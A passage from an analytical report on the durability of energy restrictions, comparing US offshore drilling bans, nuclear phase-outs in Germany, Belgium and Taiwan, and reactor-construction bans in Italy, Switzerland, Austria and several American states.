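| Eastern Gulf statute | Congress and the president together | It stayed until June 2022 | Kept in 2008, replaced by a presidential order in 2022 |
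| New Zealand's permit ban | A simple majority in one chamber | It stayed | Kept in 2022, repealed in 2025 |
| England's fracking moratorium | One minister | It stayed | Lifted and restored in 2022 |
| Groningen production limit | One minister | The minister had to set a new level each year | Kept in 2022, made permanent in 2024 |

Legal form seems to matter most when politicians are closely divided. In 2008 the president wanted to drill and most of Congress did not, but Congress had to give way because the ban would lapse unless its riders were renewed. The ban stayed lapsed in 2009 because nobody cared enough to bring the riders back. In New Zealand, by contrast, all three governing parties wanted repeal, and no ordinary statute could have stopped them.

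Groningen is the strongest evidence here that legal form isn't decisive. Its limit had weak legal protection and faced a larger price shock than any of the others, yet it held, probably because people there could feel the harm. Most bans address risks that voters never see, but the Dutch could see the cracked walls in Groningen. England's earthquakes did less damage but also kept local MPs opposed to drilling. In Florida, the memory of Deepwater Horizon and the threat of another spill to the tourist industry have alone been enough to keep both parties opposed.

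Differences in geology make all these bans harder to compare, because a ban lasts more easily where there is little to extract. The Atlantic has no producing oil fields and English shale may never be profitable, so neither case shows whether a ban would last over a rich deposit. The eastern Gulf and Groningen are more informative, since companies clearly wanted to drill in the eastern Gulf and already had wells at Groningen.

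Comparing how long statutes and orders last would not isolate the effect of legal form either, because the coalitions that get statutes are stronger than those that settle for orders, as in Foster's model.

End dates offer a way to avoid this problem. When Congress set June 2022 as the end of the eastern Gulf ban, it could not know what petrol would cost then. A researcher could collect every drilling restriction whose end date legislators fixed years ahead, and compare those that expired when petrol was expensive with those that expired when it was cheap. If supporters renewed both groups equally often, automatic expiry would be less dangerous in a crisis than 2008 suggests. The researcher would have to count early replacements, such as Trump's 2020 order, as renewals, and track how many permanent bans were lifted over the same years.

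A court ruling could provide another test. If judges decide that only Congress can reopen waters a president has closed, Biden's withdrawal would come back into force, provided it was lawful. Its opponents would then need both chambers of Congress to vote to end it, at a time when the White House wants to drill and oil costs more than it did before the war.

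## Nuclear shutdown laws: does dismantling make them final?

Dismantling a reactor ought to protect a restriction better than sealing a gas well does, because a company can drill a new well in months but needs many years to build a reactor. Germany, Belgium and Taiwan were all closing working reactors to meet fixed deadlines when gas prices hit their record in 2022. Between September of that year and April 2023, they shut six reactors with a combined capacity of about 7 gigawatts.

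Germany, Belgium and Taiwan responded differently to the crisis of 2026. Germany let the dismantling continue. Belgium's government offered to buy the country's whole nuclear fleet and stop dismantling it, and Taiwan's state power company applied to restart a plant that had closed ten months earlier. If dismantling is what makes a shutdown final, these differences should depend on how much of each plant was still standing.

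### Germany's last three reactors

Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors. That August, an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act closed eight at once and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Greens all voted for it, so for years no party with a chance of governing wanted to undo it.

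When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany had three reactors left: Isar 2 in Bavaria, Neckarwestheim 2 in Baden-Württemberg and Emsland in Lower Saxony. They produced about 6% of German electricity in 2022. Most of the phase-out had already happened in years of cheap gas, and the crisis led Germany to reconsider only the last part.

In March 2022 the economy and environment ministries, both under Green ministers, advised against keeping the three reactors running. Their owners had planned for years to stop that December and had no fuel on order, and new fuel would take a year or more to arrive. The reactors had also skipped a ten-yearly safety review due in 2019, because the law excused plants that were about to close. As prices rose that summer, during the worst gas shortage in Europe's history, the Free Democrats asked to run all three into 2024, while the Greens would accept keeping at most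 two as a reserve. Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the argument in October by ordering that all three could run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past the planned exit. They ran on their existing fuel, at falling power.

Before the 2025 election, the Christian Democrats planned to restart some closed reactors. Opponents collected 150,000 signatures in a few days, according to *Phasing out nuclear power* (de Rougemont and Debiez, 2026), an article from the anti-nuclear movement. The Social Democrats refused to include a restart in the coalition agreement, and Friedrich Merz, who needed their support to become chancellor, conceded.

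Merz ruled out a return to nuclear power in March 2026 and called the exit irreversible, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree*. In April Jens Spahn, who leads Merz's Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, nevertheless suggested rebuilding closed plants. But in May his group helped vote down a motion from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to stop the dismantling and appoint experts to study a restart, according to the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Expertenkommission zur Prüfung der Wiederinbetriebnahme abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke* (2026). That vote is weak evidence of what Christian Democrats think about reactors, since their leader has ruled out any cooperation with the AfD.

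### What a closed reactor loses

Merz's "irreversible" covers several losses, and some are much easier to make good than others.

| Loss | How it happens | What a return would take |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The right to generate power ends | A change in the law and a new safety review |
| Fuel | The owner stops ordering it and empties the core | New fuel, ordered a year or more ahead |
| Staff | Operators retire, leave or retrain for dismantling | Hiring, and long training for control-room crews |
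| Proof of quality | Routine testing of parts stops | Testing the parts again or replacing them |
| Pipes, pumps and turbines | Workers take them out | New parts made to an old design |
| Reactor vessel | Workers cut it up | Something close to a new reactor |
| Cooling towers | Workers knock them down | New concrete towers |
| Site | The owner builds something else there | Moving the new equipment or working around it |

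In the winter of 2022 the German reactors lacked only licences and new fuel. A parliament can restore a licence in weeks if it has the votes. Fuel takes longer, because manufacturers make it to fit a particular reactor. Owners stop ordering it well before the closing date, so a phase-out becomes harder to reverse before any reactor stops.

The loss of proof is harder to see. *Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke Neckarwestheim II und Philippsburg* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) contains the state environment ministry's August 2026 account of the state's two youngest reactors. After a permanent shutdown, many parts no longer have a safety function, so the owner no longer has to test and maintain them to the strict standard for a working plant. A pump can therefore look untouched but be unusable because nobody can show that it is sound.

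By then, workers at Neckarwestheim 2 were removing the main pipes and pumps that carried cooling water through the reactor. At Philippsburg 2, which closed at the end of 2019, the fuel and the cooling towers were gone. The site now has a converter station that brings in wind power from northern Germany, and the plant's owner, EnBW, is building one of the country's largest batteries there.

The reactor vessel matters far more than the cooling towers in deciding whether a shutdown can be reversed. It is a single thick steel forging, or a few welded together, and the rest of the plant is built around it. Cooling towers, like the two 160-metre ones that the utility RWE blew up at Gundremmingen in Bavaria in October 2025, are ordinary concrete shells, and some plants never had them. Brokdorf, for example, took its cooling water from the Elbe.

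Germany's Atomic Energy Act requires owners to dismantle a closed nuclear plant without delay, and since 2017 they can no longer seal one up and leave it for decades. The last three reactors received their dismantling licences between April 2023 and September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026). The United States lets owners wait. Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022, still had its main components when its new owner decided to restart it, and in 2025 the regulator approved its return to operating status. The protection that dismantling gives a shutdown law therefore depends on an ordinary legal duty, which a parliament can suspend while a plant can still be restored.

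### Could Germany rebuild them?

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers, including past heads of Emsland and Philippsburg, wrote to Merz that reactivation was "a technically feasible and sensible option". World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* reports that they relied on a study by Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy in Chicago, and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. The study concludes that Germany could modernise up to 14 closed reactors.

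An AfD motion in Baden-Württemberg quotes estimates for rebuilding two of the closed reactors. Neckarwestheim 2 would cost 1.7 billion euros and take 47 months. Philippsburg 2, which closed a little over three years earlier, would cost 4.4 billion euros and take 63 months. If the longer dismantling explains the whole difference, each additional year adds about 0.8 billion euros to the cost of a restart. Two plants are too few to establish a rate, but on these figures dismantling makes a restart steadily more expensive without ruling it out.

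The study also estimates that a rebuilt Neckarwestheim 2 could produce electricity for 42 euros per megawatt-hour, including the cost of capital. The motion puts the German wholesale price in 2025 at 90 euros. At that price and an output of 10.3 terawatt-hours a year, the plant's owner, EnBW, would earn almost 500 million euros a year after paying its investors their normal return. Yet EnBW has repeatedly said that returning to nuclear power would be unprofitable and that the dismantling is practically irreversible. Companies seldom turn down that much money, so either the estimate is much too low, or EnBW expects prices to fall, or it fears that a later government would close the plant again.

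In the Bundestag committee, the Greens objected that every low estimate for reactivation came from lobby groups and none from an operator. KernD, the German nuclear industry's association, had estimated that reactivation would cost one to three billion euros a plant and take about three years. The Greens pointed to Flamanville 3 in France, a new reactor whose cost rose from 3.3 billion euros to 23.7 billion. The Social Democrats added that companies that would be paid to rebuild a plant see it differently from those that would have to run it. Economy minister Katherina Reiche, a Christian Democrat, calls the exit "a huge mistake", but taz reported that even her ministry considers reactivation expensive and disputes a figure of 10 billion euros that some of her party colleagues have used.

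The managers blame the operators' reluctance on the rules that separate power generation from the grid, and they think other investors would come forward if the law allowed it. They may be right, but nobody seems to have restarted a commercial reactor after workers had cut out its main cooling circuit, so the estimates can't be checked against a completed project.

The engineers are probably right that Germany could rebuild at least the last three reactors, and Merz is right that this would not help him in the current crisis. On the Radiant study's timetable, which assumes that preparations begin in January 2027, Neckarwestheim 2 would be ready around the end of 2030. In 2022 Germany was giving up power from running reactors, but by 2026 it was giving up only the chance to start a long construction project, so rising costs were a much weaker argument for repeal.

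### Belgium's offer to buy the fleet

Belgium's law of January 2003 banned new reactors and limited each of the existing seven to 40 years, so the last would close in 2025. Parliament began to loosen the law long before any gas shortage, with amendments in 2013 and 2015 that gave the three oldest reactors another ten years.

In March 2022, within a month of the Russian invasion, the Belgian government decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035, even though the coalition included two Green parties that had long defended the phase-out. It did not try to save the others. Doel 3 closed on 23 September 2022, four weeks after the European gas price peaked, and Tihange 2 followed in January 2023. Ten years earlier, inspectors had found thousands of small flaws in the steel of both reactor vessels. The regulator later cleared both reactors to run, but the flaws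 still made them poor candidates for an extension.

Belgium needed long negotiations to keep two reactors running, because Engie, the French company that owns most of the Belgian fleet, had planned to leave nuclear power. Under the final deal, the Belgian state became half-owner of both reactors and took responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for 15 billion euros, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The physical work was modest, with each reactor offline for a little over three months in 2025 for inspection and maintenance before restarting. Radiant estimates that restarting Neckarwestheim 2, which has been closed since 2023, would take nearly four years.

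On 15 May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Voters had moved away from the Greens in the 2024 election, and a new coalition under Bart De Wever had promised the change. The new law allows Doel 4 and Tihange 3 to run until 2045 and lifts the ban on building reactors. S&P Global's *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions* (2025) notes that the law did not change the closing dates of the three oldest reactors. One had already shut in February, and the other two closed later that year, after the repeal. Engie had ruled out extending them. Vincent Verbeke, who runs its Belgian business, also called it "unthinkable" to operate Doel 4 and Tihange 3 beyond 2035.

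The government responded by seeking to replace the owner. On 30 April 2026, two months into the Gulf war, it signed a letter of intent with Engie to take over all seven reactors, including their staff, subsidiaries and dismantling obligations. Turki (2026) reported in *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants* that the agreement would suspend the dismantling of the five closed units. According to Pacheco in *Belgium reopens the nuclear door in high-stakes deal with Engie*, the war had by then raised electricity prices by more than half.

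No sale had followed by early December. The two sides missed their targets of 1 October and 4 November, and gave themselves until 12 December. They said in a joint statement that "significant differences remain", mainly over the price. De Wever has prepared draft laws that would force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

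The price shock probably sped up the offer, though the coalition had wanted longer lifetimes and new reactors since early 2025. The case shows one way a crisis can undo a shutdown even when no closed reactor can help in time. A government can stop dismantling within weeks at little cost, then decide after the crisis what to do with the reactors that might benefit.

### Taiwan's restart application

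Taiwan closed its reactors one at a time as their 40-year licences ran out. It kept to that schedule through the first energy crisis, shutting one reactor in March 2023, one in July 2024 and the last, Maanshan 2, on 17 May 2025. Nuclear power supplied around 14% of the island's electricity in 2015. By 2025 liquefied natural gas supplied about 48%, nearly all of it imported.

A proposal to restart Maanshan failed in a referendum on 23 August 2025. About 4.3 million people voted for it and 1.5 million against, but the law requires votes in favour from at least a quarter of all eligible voters, or about 5 million people. In November 2026, a referendum on abolishing the nuclear-free policy met the same threshold, with 7.4 million votes in favour and 4.6 million against.

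Turnout seems to explain the different results better than the war does. It rose from 29.5% to 62.8%, while the share in favour fell from about 74% of valid votes to 62%. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes to End Nuclear-Free* (2026) attributes much of the rise to a change in the referendum law that allowed the vote to be held on the same day as local elections. Few people had campaigned on the question. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy and reopen door to nuclear* (2026), thinks the opposition Kuomintang used the referendum to bring its supporters to the polls. The two questions differed, so the percentages don't measure a loss of support for nuclear power. They do suggest that the first proposal failed because too few people voted for it to meet the threshold, and that the second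 passed because it was held alongside local elections.

President Lai Ching-te had changed course on nuclear power in March 2026, well before the second vote. His Democratic Progressive Party had opposed it since the party's founding in 1986. The environmental group Citizen of the Earth compared his claim to have achieved a nuclear-free Taiwan to a smoker's claim to have quit after one day without smoking.

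Lai told business leaders that even without reactors, the island's power supply would be stable until 2032, with reserve margins above 10% every day, the Taipei Times reported. He cited the electricity needs of artificial intelligence, as well as the changed law, growth and low-carbon demand. His party had just closed the last reactor, so he had a motive to say that closing it had done no harm. But his statement about supply is more credible because it weakened the case for his own plan, and it counts against shortage as the sole cause.

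It does not rule out fear of a shortage, because a reserve margin measures whether there are enough power stations, and a gas-fired station with no gas still counts towards it. Lai said in the same speech that Taiwan held enough gas for 12 to 14 days. Taipower, the state utility, plans a first order of fuel for Maanshan that would last at least a year and a half. Taiwan fears a Chinese blockade, so that difference was already a reason to want reactors before the war, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it more pressing.

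The restart is slow. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that Taipower applied in March and the Nuclear Safety Commission finished reviewing the plan in September. Taipower must now carry out safety inspections, which it expects to take 18 to 24 months. It must also show that the plant has aged well and could withstand an earthquake, which matters because a fault runs close by. The commission will then check the results and decide whether to grant a new operating licence. The economy ministry hopes to restart the plant in 2028, but if the inspections began in October 2026, they would end between spring and autumn of that year, leaving little room for delay. The second plant, Guosheng near Taipei, is about a year behind.

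After the referendum, the cabinet said that it would respect the result, but that a restart still depended on safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. These conditions could delay a restart for a long time. Chao, Wei and Yang (2026), who belong to a climate group that opposes the restart, point out in *Taiwan's Nuclear Phase-out* that Taiwan has no site for a permanent waste store and no law on how to choose one for the most radioactive waste. They also cite polls in which around 60% of people want a larger share of nuclear power, and more than 60% would not accept a plant in their own neighbourhood.

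The same waste problem helped preserve Guosheng. When its reactors closed, the cooling pools were full and Taipower had nowhere else to put the last fuel, so it stayed in the reactors and the main dismantling could not begin. Taiwanese rules also allow 25 years for dismantling a plant. Even in Taiwan, though, time has ruled out one of the three plants. The government has left Chinshan, the oldest, out of its restart plans; it last produced power in 2017.

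### Why the three countries diverged

The state of the plants explains part of the pattern. Taiwan is trying to restart a plant it had barely begun to dismantle, while Germany is leaving alone plants that have lost essential parts. But De Wever asked Engie to stop work on Belgium's Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which had by then been closed for longer than Germany's last three reactors, so an early closing date isn't enough to make a shutdown final. How much workers had removed from each plant also matters, and German law made owners dismantle them quickly, so this comparison can't completely separate engineering from politics.

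Coalition partners explain more of the difference between Belgium and Germany. In both countries, the largest party in government after the most recent election wanted nuclear power back. De Wever could form a majority without the Greens, but Merz needed either the Social Democrats or the AfD. An April 2025 poll cited by Inayatullah (2025) in *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout plan* found that 55% of Germans favoured a reversal, so public opinion does not explain the contrast, at least not in a simple way.

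In Taiwan the opposition parties held a majority in the legislature and passed the law that made longer reactor lifetimes possible, which President Lai then named as one of his reasons for the restart plan. His own supporters had also become more favourable to nuclear power. In a poll from late March 2026, reported in Chao's *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited*, 47.7% of them thought its advantages outweighed its disadvantages, up from about 34% five years earlier. The share who thought the disadvantages were greater fell from about half to 29.4% over the same period. Some of them may have followed Lai, who had announced the plan that month, but one speech is unlikely to have caused the whole change.

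Ownership affects how quickly a repeal leads to electricity. State-owned Taipower submitted its application within days of Lai's speech, while Engie, which answers to shareholders, has held up the Belgian plan for seven months. But public ownership doesn't guarantee that a company will do what the national government wants. EnBW belongs almost entirely to the state of Baden-Württemberg and a group of local districts, which gives the state government partial control over the German shutdown. That government agrees with the shutdown, and its environment minister, Thekla Walker, a Green, has rejected both forcing EnBW to reopen a reactor and paying for its losses.

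Compensation also weakened pressure from utilities for repeal. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities 2.4 billion euros for electricity and investments they had lost because of the 2011 law, and they dropped their lawsuits. The utilities had already paid about 24 billion euros into a public fund that took over the storage of their waste. A company that has settled its claims and moved its engineers to dismantling work has much less reason to lobby for a return to nuclear power. Belgium's 2023 waste deal also relieved Engie of a large risk, but the state now wants to buy the nuclear plants Engie meant to close, and the two have to agree on their value. Taiwan didn't need a settlement because a state company ran its reactors until their licences ended.

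Demand from chip factories and data centres is the most likely explanation for what changed in Taiwan between the two crises. The high gas prices of 2022 and 2023 did not lead the ruling party to keep any reactor open. By 2026 the expected growth in electricity use was much larger, and it came from the island's most important exporters. High prices then strengthened their argument. In October, business groups asked for a faster restart, after the war had added more than 70 billion New Taiwan dollars (about 2.15 billion US dollars) to Taipower's gas costs by the end of August, according to Liu (2026) in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom*.

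Running Maanshan would have avoided only a fraction of that increase. The plant could supply about 5.5% of the island's electricity, roughly a ninth of what gas supplies. It would have cut the extra cost by about 8 billion New Taiwan dollars and also saved the normal price of the gas it replaced. That would have helped, but a utility facing the whole bill would still have been in financial trouble. Long-term demand explains a plan for 2028 better than the 2026 fuel bill does. American pressure may also have contributed. Chao, Wei and Yang describe it as growing, but Chang Chun-hao, a political scientist at Tunghai University, sees no evidence that it caused the reversal.

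Dismantling seems to make a shutdown harder to reverse only after political opposition to a restart has lasted long enough for the work to advance. A German government that wanted the reactors back in the summer of 2023 would have found three nearly complete plants that needed fuel, staff, a safety review and a licence. But gas was much cheaper by then, the parties in power had just closed the reactors, and dismantling began. The next shock came almost three years after the last reactor closed. The Social Democrats' refusal now has to hold only until the remaining dismantling is done. The next federal election is due in early 2029, and a government that wanted nuclear power after that might well find a new reactor more attractive than a rebuilt one. It would have to repeal the ban on building reactors, and demolishing the old plants does not make that ban harder to repeal.

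## Bans on building reactors: does a popular vote protect them?

Germany's ban on new reactors is part of an ordinary statute, which a majority in the Bundestag could repeal. Italy, Switzerland and Austria stopped building reactors after national votes. Those votes ought to make repeal harder, since a government that lifts such a ban overrules its voters. A price shock should also threaten a construction ban less than a shutdown law, since new reactors would open too late to help.

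In 2026 the Italian parliament opened the way to new reactors, and the Swiss parliament voted to lift the country's ban. Austria's ban has held since 1978, although it rests on by far the closest popular vote of the three.

### Italy's two votes

Under Italy's constitution, a referendum can repeal all or part of an existing law if more than half of eligible voters take part, but it can't create a new law. Italians have never voted directly on whether to close their reactors. In November 1987, about eighteen months after the Chernobyl accident, three referendum questions concerned nuclear power. More than 70% of voters supported each proposal, ending the government's power to choose sites when local councils would not, payments to councils that accepted a plant, and the state utility's right to join nuclear projects abroad. None of these changes closed a reactor, but the governments that followed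 treated the result as a vote against nuclear power itself. They abandoned the plants under construction and shut the last two working reactors in 1990.

High oil prices helped to start Italy's nuclear revival, but the government continued with it after they fell. Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won the April 2008 election as oil rose towards a record $147 a barrel, and within weeks it announced that it would start building reactors before its term ended. By the time parliament passed the law to revive nuclear power in July 2009, the recession had cut the oil price by more than half. Italian electricity demand fell by almost 6% that year.

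The Fukushima accident came in March 2011, before anyone had chosen a site for a new reactor in Italy. Opponents had already obtained a referendum on the law allowing new reactors. The government declared a one-year moratorium, and parliament then repealed most of the law in the hope of making the vote unnecessary. Berlusconi said in April that a vote so soon after the accident would rule out nuclear power for many years, and that a pause would let opinion calm down. The courts let the vote go ahead in June. Turnout was about 55%, and 94% voted against new reactors, or roughly half of the electorate.

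Berlusconi's forecast was right. Italy went fifteen years without a nuclear construction law, even during the gas crisis of 2022, when it was burning gas for about half of its electricity. The vote also had some legal force. On the same two days in June 2011 as the nuclear vote, voters repealed rules on local public services, and parliament largely re-enacted them within two months. The Constitutional Court struck down the new rules in 2012, holding that parliament can't restore what voters have repealed unless the political situation or the facts have changed. The court set no fixed period, but a government that waits fifteen years and several elections should have little trouble meeting that test.

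### The Italian law of 2026

The new law passed the Chamber of Deputies by 155 votes to 86 in June 2026 and the Senate by 81 to 51 on 23 September. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) describes it as a delegating law, in which parliament sets the aims and the government writes the detailed rules. It does not approve any plants or name any sites. The government has 12 months to issue decrees on which reactors companies may build, how to license them, how to choose sites and what to do with the waste.

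Italy's two votes removed the laws needed to build reactors but did not formally ban construction. Supporters of nuclear power therefore had to pass a new law, and they won't have finished until the decrees are in force.

Italy's return to nuclear power began before the war in the Gulf. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) traces it to a parliamentary motion of May 2023, and the cabinet approved the bill in October 2025. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni took office in October 2022, at the end of the worst year for European gas prices, so the effects of the first energy crisis and the change of government are hard to separate. Her government cites growing demand, climate targets and the insecurity that Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The same article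 cites a poll from June 2026 in which about 55% of Italians supported next-generation plants.

The term "next-generation" lets the government argue that it isn't overruling voters. Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, the energy minister, said that nuclear power "is not a return to the past". The plan centres on small modular reactors, which didn't exist as a commercial product when Italians voted. A new design gives politicians a reason to treat a popular vote as out of date, because voters were judging the technology of their day.

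The new design may not be cheaper. ABC News reports industry estimates of 3 to 6 billion euros for one 300-megawatt reactor, or 10,000 to 20,000 euros per kilowatt. Flamanville 3, the French project that German Greens cite as a warning, cost about 14,500 euros per kilowatt. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, because none of the places judged suitable has agreed to host one. Pichetto Fratin hopes for a first reactor in 2033 or 2034.

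Opponents could force a third vote with 500,000 signatures, but the turnout rule now makes it hard for them to win. Referendums of this kind in 2016 (on offshore drilling), 2022 and 2025 all failed because too few people voted. Unless another accident brings voters out, a referendum against the new law would probably fail for the same reason.

### Switzerland's moratorium and ban

Swiss voters have decided on nuclear power more often than any others. In September 1990, 54.5% approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants, while 53% rejected a proposal to phase out the existing ones. The moratorium lapsed in 2000, and in 2003, 58% voted against bringing it back. There was no energy crisis at the time, but Chernobyl was 17 years in the past, and the moratorium's supporters now had to win a vote to restore it. By the end of 2008, power companies had applied to build three new plants.

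The Swiss government suspended applications to build new reactors within days of the Fukushima accident. In May 2017, 58% of voters approved an energy law that banned new plants from January 2018. That figure overstates how many people voted for a ban, because the same law raised support for renewable power. The ban also cost very little at first, because the law let existing reactors run for as long as they were safe, and four of them still produce about 30% of the country's electricity. The costs will come as these reactors close, starting with the two at Beznau in 2032 and 2033 (Blackburn, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*).

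Switzerland struggles most to meet its electricity demand in winter, when rivers run low and solar panels produce less. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the country imported about 6.8 terawatt-hours more than it exported in the winter of 2025–26, roughly a fifth of its consumption. A single large reactor of 1,600 megawatts, running continuously for six months, would produce about 7 terawatt-hours, which explains much of its appeal. But it could hardly open before the 2040s, and by then the country would probably need it to replace old reactors.

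### Who would pay

In June 2024 the National Council, the lower house, voted 97 to 88 against even having the government study the conditions for new reactors, according to The Swiss Times' *National Council does not want to review framework conditions* (2024). Two years later it voted to lift the ban. No federal election took place in between, so a change of parliament can't explain the reversal.

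Centre-right parties and business groups collected enough signatures for "Stop the Blackout", a popular initiative that would create a constitutional right to every climate-friendly form of power. In August 2024, a year and a half before the Gulf war, the government responded with a milder alternative that would only remove the ban from the Nuclear Energy Act. The war strengthened the security-of-supply argument for the bill while parliament was debating it.

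The Council of States, the upper house, approved the change in March 2026 by a majority of 14. The lower house nearly stopped it over money. After ten hours of debate, World Radio Switzerland reports, members voted 100 to 97 for a motion by Priska Wismer-Felder of the Centre party to return the bill until the government had explained who would pay for a new plant. The Swiss Parliament's *Abstimmungsprotokoll* (2026) shows that her party decided the result, with 25 of its group voting for the return and 6 against. Every Social Democrat, Green and Green Liberal who voted supported the motion, and nobody from the two main right-wing parties did.

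The upper house voted 28 to 16 against returning the bill, and the lower house had to vote again that week. On 18 June the lower house also rejected the motion to return the bill, by 100 to 98, according to blue News' *Swiss parliament lifts ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). It then approved the bill by 108 to 87, so several members who had wanted an answer about money voted for it without one. Both houses did add a condition that the government may authorise a plant only if its financing is secure.

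Opponents of the bill needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and handed in more than 131,000. The vote will take place on 28 February 2027. A simple majority will decide, with no minimum turnout.

SRF's *Atomkraft* reports that in a poll of 1,015 voters taken between 23 March and 15 April 2026, 50% supported lifting the ban and 44% opposed it. That lead is about the size of its margin of error, and the poll was paid for by the power industry's association, which is campaigning for a Yes. An online poll in September 2024 had found 53% in favour, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026), so the first weeks of the war don't seem to have increased support for the change. Support for the blackout initiative rose from 46% to 55% in a year, perhaps because more people wanted the secure supply it also promises.

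The Centre party remains split. Most of its members in the upper house had backed the bill in March, but on 28 November its delegates voted 134 to 85 to recommend a No. The losing side cited growing electricity use, including by data centres, according to Südostschweiz's *Die Mitte will keine neuen Atomkraftwerke zulassen*. Gerhard Pfister, a former party president, argued that voters should be able to recognise the party's position in an election year.

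The companies that might build a reactor want the ban lifted but have no plan to build one. The utilities Axpo, Alpiq and BKW belong to the alliance campaigning for a Yes, which stresses that lifting the ban "does not mean that a new nuclear power plant will be built". *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), by the opposing alliance Nein zu neuen AKW, quotes BKW's head of production, who called new plants unrealistic under present conditions and expected the cost to be near the top of a range of 10 to 40 billion francs.

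### Austria's finished reactor

In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a completed reactor at Zwentendorf. The No side won with 50.5%, a lead of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and many conservatives who did not oppose nuclear power probably voted No to get rid of him. He stayed in office, and in December parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity.

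The hardest test of Austria's ban came within weeks, when the Iranian revolution set off the second oil shock. Austria had a new nuclear plant sitting idle that could have been running within months. In 1980 about 420,000 people signed a petition to open it, nearly three times as many as signed a rival petition against it. A second referendum might well have gone the other way. But the main parties had agreed that reopening the question would require a two-thirds majority in parliament, and the last attempt fell short in March 1985. The owners then gave up on the plant, and debate over opening it ended after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986.

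In 1999 Austria's parliament again voted unanimously, this time to put the ban into a constitutional law, which only a two-thirds majority can change. Austria kept the ban in 2022 even though it depended on Russia for most of its gas. That October it sued the European Commission for classifying nuclear investments as sustainable, but it lost the case in 2025.

There are three common explanations for why the ban has lasted. Austria has no working reactors, so no company or workforce depends on them. Hydropower supplies more than half of the country's electricity. All the main parties also oppose nuclear power.

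The Swiss and Italian cases weaken the first two explanations. Switzerland gets a similar share of its electricity from hydropower, yet its parliament has voted to lift the ban. Italy hasn't had a working reactor since 1990, yet its parliament has opened the way to new ones. Only Austria has had decades of agreement across parties. That agreement may depend on the rivers and the missing industry, since a party that opposed the ban would have had few companies or workers to support it. The ban is also less of a burden than it seems, because Austria can import electricity from neighbours that run reactors.

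### American bans that wait for a waste store

Several American states have banned new reactors until somebody solves the waste problem. California's 1976 law forbids new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that a technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste exists and has federal approval. Legislators passed it partly to draw support away from Proposition 15, a much stricter measure that voters rejected by two to one days later. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1983 because the state had justified it by the cost of unsolved waste disposal.

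A conditional ban is easier to defend than an unconditional one, because its supporters don't have to argue that the technology will never be acceptable. Meeting California's condition also depends on decisions made outside the state. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a national nuclear waste store in 1987, but the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the country still has no store. A moratorium meant to last until engineers found an answer to the waste problem has therefore acted as an indefinite ban for fifty years. When California feared blackouts in 2022, its legislature let the two old reactors at Diablo Canyon run for five more years but kept the ban on building new ones.

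No state has ended such a ban by finding that the condition was met. Legislators changed the law instead, in Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017 and West Virginia in 2022. In Montana, voters decided in 1978 that every new plant would need their approval in a statewide vote. The legislature repealed that rule in 2021 without putting the repeal to voters.

Rising demand for power can't explain the earliest of these repeals, because American electricity use had been flat for a decade. Gas was also cheap, and unemployment was low. Republicans controlled the legislatures of Wisconsin and Kentucky, and several of these states were looking for something to replace ageing coal plants.

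Illinois fits the demand explanation better. It has more reactors than any other state, but in 1987 it banned new ones until the government could dispose of the waste. Governor J. B. Pritzker, a Democrat, vetoed a broad repeal in August 2023 and signed a narrower one that December, which allowed only reactors of up to 300 megawatts. In January 2026 he signed a law that allowed large ones as well. Between the two laws, forecasts of demand from data centres rose sharply. The price that the grid operator for northern Illinois pays power stations to be available rose about ninefold for the year beginning in June 2025. Pritzker was governor throughout, so a change of party can't be the cause, and he signed the full repeal seven weeks before the Gulf war began.

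### Does a vote entrench a ban?

Swedish voters supported a gradual phase-out of nuclear power in an advisory referendum in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow new reactors to replace old ones, without a second referendum.

| Vote against new reactors | First law to reverse it | Years | What voters could do |
|---|---|---|---|
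| Montana, 1978 | Repeal in 2021 | 43 | The legislature did not ask them |
| Austria, 1978 | None | 48 so far | No second vote took place |
| Sweden, 1980 | Replacement reactors allowed in 2010 | 30 | Parliament did not ask them |
| Italy, 1987 | Revival law of 2009 | 22 | They stopped it in 2011 |
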